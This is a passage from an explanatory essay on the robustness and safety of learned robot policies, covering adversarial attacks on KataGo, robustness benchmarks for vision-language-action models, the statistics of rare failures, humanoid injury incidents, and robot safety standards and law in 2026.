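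This attacker started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent will move as AlphaZero would, but the attacker's search predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. It did not need to see the network's weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the finished KataGo, so training began against an earlier version. The opponents then became stronger, and later they also searched more before each move.

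The first attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and ended the game while it was behind under the strict rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule against premature passing, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second attacker against the corrected program, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training.

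The second attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3 percent against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting much stronger than the best human players. With ten million simulations, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Amateurs can easily beat the attacker because it plays ordinary Go badly.

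People can use the same attack. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The same player also won when the bot started with nine extra stones, a very large advantage. Others have since repeated the attack by hand against several other leading programs.

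### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions containing such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

For their second defence, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer suspected that it had learned a local test for whether a group of stones is safe, which fails on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points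 directly.

| Defence | Attacker | Defender's simulations per move | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, version of December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, version of May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
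| The same program | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same program | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Attackers beat every defence, although the defences made attacks take more computation. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, but it rarely won once the defender searched more. In the arms race, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95 percent of the time, then lost to an attack using a ring that a human player would consider only slightly different. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

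*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers. On 24 recorded games from the original attacker, this design lowered the probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 percent. Because the recorded attacks were fixed, the result doesn't show how the network would fare against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

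### What self-play leaves out

In theory, an idealized form of self-play leads to an optimal policy, which no opponent can exploit. KataGo's losses show that a superhuman program can still be far from optimal. The fifth premise, that a copy of oneself is a good enough training partner when the other player is an opponent, is therefore only partly true even in Go. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A copy has the same strength and the same misconceptions, so it is unlikely to try a strategy that looks terrible against everybody else.

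Self-play is probably only part of the explanation. The conventional network in the experiment by Ju and colleagues had learned from a million human games, in which large rings are presumably also rare. The common factor may be that both kinds of training included too few of them.

Cooperative agents can have similar weaknesses. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a search for partners that expose the weaknesses of an *Overcooked* agent without simply sabotaging the game. In the Cramped Room layout, a self-play agent scored 240 points with a copy of itself but 4.6 with the worst partner found. Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents had done almost as well in that layout with unfamiliar partners as with their copies. Self-play agents can apparently do well with typical unfamiliar partners and still fail badly with a particular one.

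### The objection that nobody is attacking

A flaw that takes a lot of effort to find arguably hardly matters in ordinary use. A dinner guest doesn't spend months looking for a movement that confuses the robot. Training the ring attack took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before them.

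The objection is right about this kind of flaw, but that also means years of trouble-free use did not reveal it. Once the games were public, anyone with enough skill could copy the method. A child who discovers that a certain gesture makes the robot drop things may well repeat it for fun.

Interference can also do damage when it isn't deliberate. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), a study of self-play agents in small poker games, a program made some of an agent's moves unavailable. One agent's average result fell by 1.76 points when the program chose the moves to cause the most damage, and by 0.76 when it chose them at random. For robots, the objection therefore depends on how well policies perform under changes that nobody designed to defeat them, such as a moved lamp or a bumped camera.

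### Small changes to familiar tasks

LIBERO, the simulated household benchmark on which SRPO reached 99.2 percent, is the most widely reported test for vision-language-action models. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted almost imperceptibly. A high score therefore measures average success over a very narrow distribution.

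*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of these tasks at a time. Developers have since run newer models on the same test. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports results for ΔWAM, a model that predicts future observations along with its actions. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects moved or added |
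|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 83.9 | 94.9 | 79.1 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 86.8 | 58.4 |

All five models have similar scores in the first column. The two from 2026 are more robust overall, but each still fails in more than a third of trials after at least one type of change that a household would hardly notice. Progress is also uneven across types of change. A third model from 2026, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, did just as well when the instructions changed, but its success rate fell from 88.6 to 9.8 percent when the camera moved.

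Some of the apparent robustness to wording arises because the models ignore the instruction. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object. Zhou and colleagues saw the same behaviour with a bottle of salad dressing. The arm reached for the bottle's usual place after they had removed it, and made its usual movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. Such a robot can't be relied on to leave a hot pan alone when told to. Changes in object position also caused failures. OpenVLA and π0 both scored above 90 percent on the standard tasks and 0 percent once the objects had moved far enough, while π0.5 still scored 38 percent on one group of tasks.

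Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, ran the broadest of these tests, with seven models, 22 kinds of disturbance and 93,800 trials. Success rates fell from 79–97 percent on the unchanged tasks to 40–63 percent on the disturbed ones. Blocking part of the camera image reduced success the most, to about a third of its normal rate on average. Delaying the robot's commands roughly halved it. Adding irrelevant text to the instruction brought two models close to zero even in its mildest form, while the other five kept at least 60 percent of their normal success. AVA-VLA scored slightly higher than CogACT on the unchanged tasks, 95 against 94 percent, but lower on the disturbed ones, 50 against 58 percent, so the standard score was a poor guide even to which model handled disturbances better.

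The evidence on lighting is less consistent. In *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, models succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of trials despite new shadows, colours and 500-fold changes in brightness. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), a spotlight that a program had optimized to cause failures cut OpenVLA's success rate on one group of LIBERO tasks from 84.0 to 1.6 percent. OpenVLA is only weak evidence that lighting follows the pattern seen in Go, where ordinary variation did little harm but deliberately chosen variation caused failures. It uses a single outside camera, and its success rate was only 4.4 percent under the ordinary lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus. Models that also have a wrist camera cope better.

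A physical robot's hardware can hide or create a shift. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes a test in which researchers dimmed a room to about an eleventh of its brightness, but the cameras compensated and the images were barely darker. Wear creates a shift by changing the arm while the room stays the same. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) reports that correcting for the difference between commanded and actual movements raised success rates by more than 30 percentage points on each of two used robot arms.

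### Independent tests on real robots

Simulated tests can be repeated thousands of times, but a score on one doesn't carry over even to another simulation. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 96.9 percent of LIBERO tasks and 41.4 percent of tasks in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, after training on 50 demonstrations in both cases. Some simulators predict real results well. Kadam and Parsa cite SimplerEnv, where results from simulated copies of two robot set-ups correlated strongly with results from the physical robots. Such a correlation helps researchers choose between policies, but a policy's failure rate in simulation can still differ from its failure rate on a real robot.

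Tests on real robots by people other than the developers are still few and small. In *RoboArena* (2025), according to Kadam and Parsa, evaluators at seven institutions used the same type of robot to compare two policies at a time, without knowing which was which. More than 600 comparisons produced a more accurate ranking than one central evaluation. The evaluators chose their own tasks and scenes, which helps guard against favoring policies that work only in one laboratory's setup. But a ranking shows only how policies compare, and even the best one may still fail often.

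*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) measures success rates directly, in a cheap light box that other laboratories can copy. It reports more than 800 trials with seven models, over 20 hours of robot time. ACT, an imitation-learning method from 2023, succeeded in 18 percent of trials under familiar conditions and 8 percent under changed ones. These rates are far below the usual scores on LIBERO, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. Each model attempted each variant of a task only once, and 20 hours is a short time to look for rare failures.

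### What a perfect score proves

Suppose that a robot succeeds in all of its $n$ test trials. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 successes in 100 trials, the limit is about 3 percent. The table applies the formula to several tests with no failures and to a robot that does 500 tasks a day.

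| Flawless test | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trials, as for each EXPO-FT task | 9.5% | 48 |
| 100 trials | 3.0% | 15 |
| 1,000 trials, as for RL-100 over all its tasks | 0.3% | 1.5 |

The true rates may be much lower. But even a robot known to succeed 99 percent of the time, which is better than the results above 90 percent reported for π\*0.6, would average five failures a day if it did 500 tasks. Fewer than one day in 100 would pass without a failure.

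The formula also assumes that the test trials resemble the robot's later work. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, π0.5 failed in 3 percent of normal trials and 37 percent of disturbed ones. If one task in ten in a real kitchen involves a disturbance of this kind, the overall failure rate is

$$0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 37\% = 6.4\%$$

or about twice the rate in the normal test. More than half of all the failures then come from the unusual tenth of the tasks.

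### Failures that hurt somebody

Most failures are only a nuisance. A robot that stops with a plate in its gripper has failed to clear the table but harmed nobody, while one that hits a guest's wrist on the way to the dishwasher may still be scored as successful. In the SafeDojo experiments with real arms, one method touched the obstacle in most of its successful trials. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that benchmarks for general-purpose robot policies focus on generalization rather than repeatability, speed or safety.

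*ROBOGATE* (2026) records the type of each failure. Octo-Small, an early vision-language-action model, failed in all 68 of its test scenarios. It missed the object in 54 and collided with something in 14. The zero success rate doesn't distinguish between these, although only the collisions could have injured anyone. A policy could also improve from 90 to 99 percent success by fixing its missed grasps, yet collide as often as before.

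Harmful events have to be much rarer than dropped cups, and that makes them hard to measure. If they occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, a robot needs

$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}} \approx 3{,}000{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

without a single event. One robot working around the clock would take about 342 years, and a thousand robots would take four months. A single event during that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. By the same formula, the seven hours that RL-100's juicing robot worked in a shopping mall without a failure show only that its failure rate was below about one every two hours. A major change to the policy or the hardware restarts the count, unless there is good reason to believe that the change can't make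 accidents more likely.

Testers can reduce these numbers by staging the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it. Suppose someone reaches across the arm's path once every ten hours, and the robot can hurt people only then. To keep injuries below one per million hours, the robot must mishandle fewer than one such reach in 100,000. Showing this takes about 300,000 staged reaches with a dummy hand. At one reach a minute, the test takes 5,000 hours instead of three million. A safety layer that fails independently of the policy would reduce the number further.

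An automated attacker, like the one that beat KataGo, can also look for the reaches that cause the most trouble. It can reveal a weakness long before an accident would, but not how often people will run into it. Staged tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. KataGo's developer didn't add ring positions to its training until another program had won with them.

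## Learned robots among people: injuries, standards and law

Robots have injured members of the public, but these accidents provide little evidence about learned policies. In most reported cases, a person was operating the robot, and nobody has published how its motor control worked. The best-known accidents involve a chess-playing arm and several humanoids that performed at public shows.

### The chess robot in Moscow

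In July 2022, a robot arm at a chess tournament in Moscow broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. In a video, the arm captures a piece, the boy reaches over the board to make his move, and the gripper catches his finger, as AP reported in *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022). Four adults struggled to free him. He returned the next day and finished the tournament with his finger in a cast, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy’s Finger* (2022).

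Sergei Lazarev, the president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said the boy should have given the robot time to respond. The federation's vice president called it the first incident in the robot's 15 years of playing against people. A chess program can rely on the players taking turns, but a child can still reach onto the board while a robot's arm is moving.

Neither report mentions any learning in the robot's controls. The Moscow Times printed a photograph of a robot built by Konstantin Kosteniuk, a Russian chess coach and inventor, but did not state that it was the machine in the accident. An earlier robot of his had no camera and detected moves through sensors in the pieces. When the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik held out his hand to offer a draw, that robot kept playing and nearly hit his hand, according to New Atlas' *'Chess Terminator' robot takes on former champ Kramnik in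 blitz match*. *Chesska defends World Champion title for Robot Chess* (Mukhamedov, 2012) describes a grandmaster jerking back whenever a rival robot from the German company KUKA moved a piece near him.

If the 2022 robot worked like Kosteniuk's earlier one, it would close its gripper where a piece was supposed to be, regardless of what was there, and could break a finger without any learned component. Even if the program that chose the moves had learned chess by self-play, choosing better moves would not have protected the boy.

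### Humanoids at public shows

A humanoid robot at a show can combine remote control, scripted movement and learned control. An employee with a remote control decides when it kicks, a recording of a human fighter defines the kick, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning turns the recording into motor commands that keep the robot upright. Researchers have trained such a policy on kung fu movements and run it on the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. Nobody has established whether the robots in the accidents below worked this way.

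The worst reported injury happened on 12 November 2025 at the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei, China, when a humanoid moved forward and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a visit with her kindergarten class. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. An employee was steering the robot by remote control and "did not properly judge the safe distance", a museum official said (City News Service, *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*, 2026). The company that ran the show confirmed to China Newsweek that Unitree had made the robot (中国新闻周刊, *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026). Local officials said the robot was in a test rehearsal for a show that had not yet opened (Yangcheng Evening News, 羊城晚报, *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether the company had modified the robot, it replied only that it provided operating services.

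The table lists this accident with three others from 2026.

| Place and date | What set off the movement | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Science museum, Xiangyang, November 2025 | An employee with a remote control | Four lost teeth, three stitches |
| Shopping plaza, Chengdu, February 2026 | Unknown; the robot left its preset route | An elderly person knocked down and bruised |
| Haidilao restaurant, Cupertino, California, early 2026 | An employee started the wrong dance by accident | Plates and chopsticks knocked off a table |
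| Amusement park, Urumqi, June 2026 | Staff, according to the boy's parents | A boy kicked in the abdomen, not seriously hurt |

The parents' claim about the Urumqi robot comes from *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet RT en Español. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a G1 and leaves the cause of the kick open. In Cupertino, the restaurant's employees blamed human error, according to ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) and Ngo's *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (2026). The restaurant said it had moved the robot closer to the diners at a customer's request. The Chengdu incident is the only one of the four where the published account suggests a fault in the robot's own control,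 but China Newsweek gives no cause.

Learning may still have played a part in the kicks. A policy trained to imitate a recorded kick is rewarded for matching the recording. The kick in Urumqi, which NDTV described as a "perfect roundhouse kick", may have scored well under such a reward. Unless the designers put bystanders into the simulator and penalize hitting them, this training does not teach the policy to stop for a child.

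### What the makers know about injuries

In mid-2026, humanoid makers told *The Wall Street Journal* that they were unaware of anyone whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. The article, which Mint republished, also mentions a robot in China that kicked a small child. The makers may well have been sincere. The girl in Xiangyang had lost her teeth months earlier, but the newspaper reports of her injury date from August 2026, when her family was disputing compensation with the museum and the operator. If the parties had settled quickly, the accident might never have become public. Whether four lost milk teeth and a scar on the face count as a serious injury also depends on the definition.

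China Newsweek quotes experts who want a duty to report accidents with robots in public places. Without one, published cases are a biased sample, because a kick caught on video spreads further than a finger crushed in a warehouse. Existing databases must also be used with care. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the Xiangyang injury to "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", but the museum had blamed an employee with a remote control. A count of accidents caused by autonomous robots would be wrong if it relied on such entries.

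Even a complete list of injuries would not give an injury rate, because nobody knows how many hours humanoids spend near people. China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 percent of a world total of around 14,000, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China. If each robot had spent 100 hours among people, which is a guess, and none had seriously hurt anyone, the rate could still be as high as two serious injuries per million hours, by the formula for rare events in the previous section. Most of these robots went to training centres, laboratories, warehouses and factories, where few of the people nearby are children.

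A court case may reveal more about the forces involved. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, is suing the company for dismissing him after he warned that its humanoids could fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. Figure AI calls the allegations false and says it dismissed him for poor performance, as Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. Neither account is a published measurement of the forces.

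Conventional robots, which do not learn, have caused worse injuries. In April 2025, a robot arm crushed Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old mechanic, at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan. His widow's lawsuit alleges that somebody had used a special key to bypass a safety mechanism, which let Adams approach the machine while the arm could still move (Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA* summarizes the court documents). In 2023, the arm of a FANUC robot knocked a Tesla technician unconscious while he was helping to take the robot apart, according to a lawsuit described by City News Service. Both men were close to the machine for repair or dismantling, so the usual separation between robots and people no longer protected them.

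### Cages, low speeds and human supervisors

Separation is still the main protection in factories. Agility, an American company, has humanoids working in an auto-parts factory, but inside a Plexiglas cage. The cage makes the sixth premise partly true again, since a failure inside it breaks only equipment, but it also means the robots aren't yet working among people. This caution sacrifices little productivity at this stage. MERICS quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people.

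Other companies limit the harm a collision could do. Cobot, another American company, is developing wheeled robots that push carts in hospitals and sort parts in factories. They move at walking speed and have a weak grip. The Figure 03, which went into homes for testing in late 2025, has foam padding on its limbs.

In homes, people may supervise from a distance. NEO, 1X's $20,000 humanoid, does about 60 to 70 percent of its work autonomously, according to *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, a Mondaq article by a product liability lawyer. For the rest, an operator in California takes over using a virtual-reality headset. The operator can help with tasks that the policy can't do, but is less certain to prevent accidents, because they see the room through the robot's cameras and react with a delay.

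Shows rely almost entirely on the people running them for safety. One park manager told China Newsweek that anyone who can afford a humanoid can enter the business, and that beginners learn to use the remote control very easily. His own park has four trained operators, posts a safety officer at every show, and bans large or fast movements while children interact with the robot. No common standard requires these precautions. The shows in Xiangyang, Chengdu and Urumqi had no solid barriers between the robot and the audience. A barrier would have cost very little and worked whether the kick came from a script, an operator or a network.

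### A second controller that can only stop

Engineers usually add a second, much simpler controller to a robot instead of trying to prove that its main program is safe. This controller reads a few signals, such as those from a stop button, a light curtain and speed sensors on each joint, and cuts power to the motors if any is out of range. Two separate circuits read each signal, and the robot also stops if they disagree. Electricity holds the brakes open, so a broken wire closes them just as the stop button does.

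Such a controller is *safety-rated* if its maker has shown that dangerous failures are rare enough. A common grade for robots, performance level d, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. An engineer can justify that figure from the known failure rates of switches and circuits, but justifying it for a policy with millions of weights would take millions of hours of testing.

The main advantage for learned robots is that the grade doesn't depend on the policy. The second controller can stop a robot run by a badly trained network as reliably as one run by a badly written script. It therefore resembles the safety layers described earlier, but avoids their weakest part as long as it doesn't need cameras to recognize a hand.

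According to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*, one employee tried and failed to pull the robot away, and two more had to help hold it before staff could switch it off. Boran, in *The robot didn't go rogue*, blames the lack of a big red button. A button within reach would certainly have helped, but a two-legged robot may fall after someone presses it.

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

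A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, unlike an arm bolted to a table, and some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms). If such a robot loses power, "it can fall over and crush you", says Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore in the article republished by Mint.

A simple calculation shows how hard it could land. Treat the robot as a rigid, uniform body of height $L$ that topples around its feet. The top of its head then reaches the ground at a speed of

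$$v = \sqrt{3gL}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a height of 1.7 metres the speed is about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.9 metres in that time, so a person who was 3.6 metres away when the power failed could walk right under it. A robot whose knees buckle lands closer to its own feet, but where it lands then depends on its posture.

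A G1 humanoid fell during a martial arts show and hit a man in the nose, making it bleed, according to a second-hand account by the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026). The G1 is much lighter than the humanoids companies are building for factories.

Stopping the motion while leaving the motors on avoids some falls. The robot in Cupertino froze in the middle of a dance move when the staff switched it off. A frozen robot stays up only if its centre of mass is above its feet, which is often not the case during a fast step. The robot then has to put its next foot down to avoid falling, so the safest response to the stop button may be to keep moving for another second.

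The German company Neura Robotics has a different plan for its 80-kilogram humanoid, the 4NE1. Its founder, David Reger, says that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. Dexmate, a Californian company, uses a wheeled base instead of legs and puts the battery and electronics in it. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot "will not fall".

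A humanoid needs working motors and a program that controls them, whether it is recovering its balance or collapsing in place. On many humanoids, a policy trained in simulation now keeps the robot upright. A simple controller can stop the arms without relying on that policy, but it needs the policy to stop the whole robot safely, which makes the policy part of the safety system.

### Standards and laws in late 2026

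The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. When a robot shares a workspace with people, its designers can keep it a minimum distance from them, using a calculation like the one in the section on limits, or limit how hard it can press or hit. The contact limits, which ISO first published in 2016 as a separate specification, depend on the part of the body. For a sustained squeeze, the 2016 specification allows 140 newtons on a hand and 65 on the face, about the weight of 14 and 7 kilograms.

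For a sudden impact, a limit on force becomes a limit on speed. If the body gives way like a spring of stiffness $k$, the highest permissible speed is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the force limit, and $m_H$ and $m_R$ are the moving masses of the person's body part and the robot. Suppose that the limit for a blow to the chest is 280 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the mass behind the chest is 40 kilograms. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms may then travel at 0.63 metres per second. An 80-kilogram humanoid walking into somebody may do only 0.34, and the head of a falling one moves about twenty times as fast. No reduction in working speed brings a fall within such a limit.

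To address this gap, an ISO expert panel is examining what happens when a humanoid loses its stability, and it expects to publish a standard by mid-2028, according to the article in Mint. Until then, makers have to decide for themselves how to handle a loss of stability. ISO 10218 covers only industrial robots, so it would not have applied to the robots at a museum show or in a restaurant.

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, if machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess it, not just the manufacturer. Manufacturers must also keep self-evolving machines within a defined task and space, record data on safety-related decisions, and make it possible to correct the machines at any time.

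How far these provisions apply depends on what the learned policy does. A policy that keeps a heavy humanoid from falling on people arguably performs a safety function, while one that moves an arm does not if a conventional controller is there to stop the arm. It is less clear whether a network counts as self-evolving if its weights stay fixed after training. Most of the policies in the experiments above changed only during training, though some used memory to adapt their behaviour from one moment to the next.

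EU member states must adopt the revised Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026). The directive makes manufacturers liable for defects in software and AI without proof of fault. Amendments have postponed some of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The United States has no coherent framework for humanoids in homes, according to the lawyer writing for Mondaq, which leaves much to be settled by lawsuits after an injury. In Hong Kong, legislators discussed possible rules for robots after the kick in Urumqi, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

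### Whether anyone can certify a learned policy

Learned robots are hard to certify because their networks receive different input in every kitchen, and nobody can describe in a few rules what a network will do with new input. The usual objection is that industrial robots are deterministic, meaning that they follow fixed rules and repeat the same result, while humanoids that use AI are probabilistic. But a network with fixed weights can also give exactly the same output every time it receives the same input. Repeatable behavior can still hide faults, as with KataGo's weakness, which went unnoticed for years although it was perfectly repeatable.

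Some companies want safety systems to be more intelligent. Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about possible hazards and stops the robot only when conditions are unsafe. Amit Goel, who runs its robotics products, says "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". Samuel Reeves of Fort Robotics, which makes safety controllers, wants to give the robot reliable information about a person's position and pose. Such a system could let a robot work close to people without stopping every few seconds.

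But a safety system that interprets images is much harder to certify than one that reads a switch. If its decisions also depend on what the main policy is doing, the assessor has to examine how the two work together. Carey's argument that shutdown should depend on one small, verified component also applies here. It is more sensible to use cameras to let the robot work faster when they show that nobody is near, with a simple controller keeping it slow otherwise. If a camera missed a hand, the robot could still cause an accident, so the sensors that permit higher speed also need a safety rating.

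Brad Porter, the founder of Cobot, prefers to reduce the energy a robot can put into a collision. "We're not trying to crush watermelons", he says. For a light, slow robot on wheels, an assessor can test the hardest blow the motors can deliver and largely ignore how the policy chooses its movements. This addresses the certification problem, but only for jobs that need little force. The test also doesn't account for what the robot is holding, such as a kitchen knife or a pan of hot oil.

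Wei Ding, the chief executive of Noble Machines, argues that humanoid robots can improve safety by taking over work near toxic chemicals and heavy machinery. His company designs them for places such as mines and construction sites. His argument is convincing where the robot replaces the person entirely. If workers still share the site, the benefit has to outweigh the new danger of a heavy machine that can fall.

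Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls. Fewer dealt with standards, which he found lagging behind the technology.

The lawyer in Mondaq asks what counts as a robot's "design" if the robot keeps learning after it is sold. Manufacturers could avoid most of this problem by freezing and testing each version before sending it to customers, much as RECAP's robots collected experience with one policy before the next round of training. An assessor would still have to decide how much of the old evidence applies to the new version. Most of it does if only the arm's policy changed and a separate controller limits the arm's force, but the fall tests have to be repeated if the update changed how the robot balances.

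Falling may be the easiest part of a two-legged robot's behavior to certify. Engineers could separate the program that handles a fall from everything else the robot has learned, freeze it, and start it from thousands of postures, including the middle of a fast step with one motor disabled. They could then measure how far from its feet the robot lands and how hard. Reger has described how the 4NE1 should collapse, but an assessor would need those measurements before letting anyone stand next to it.
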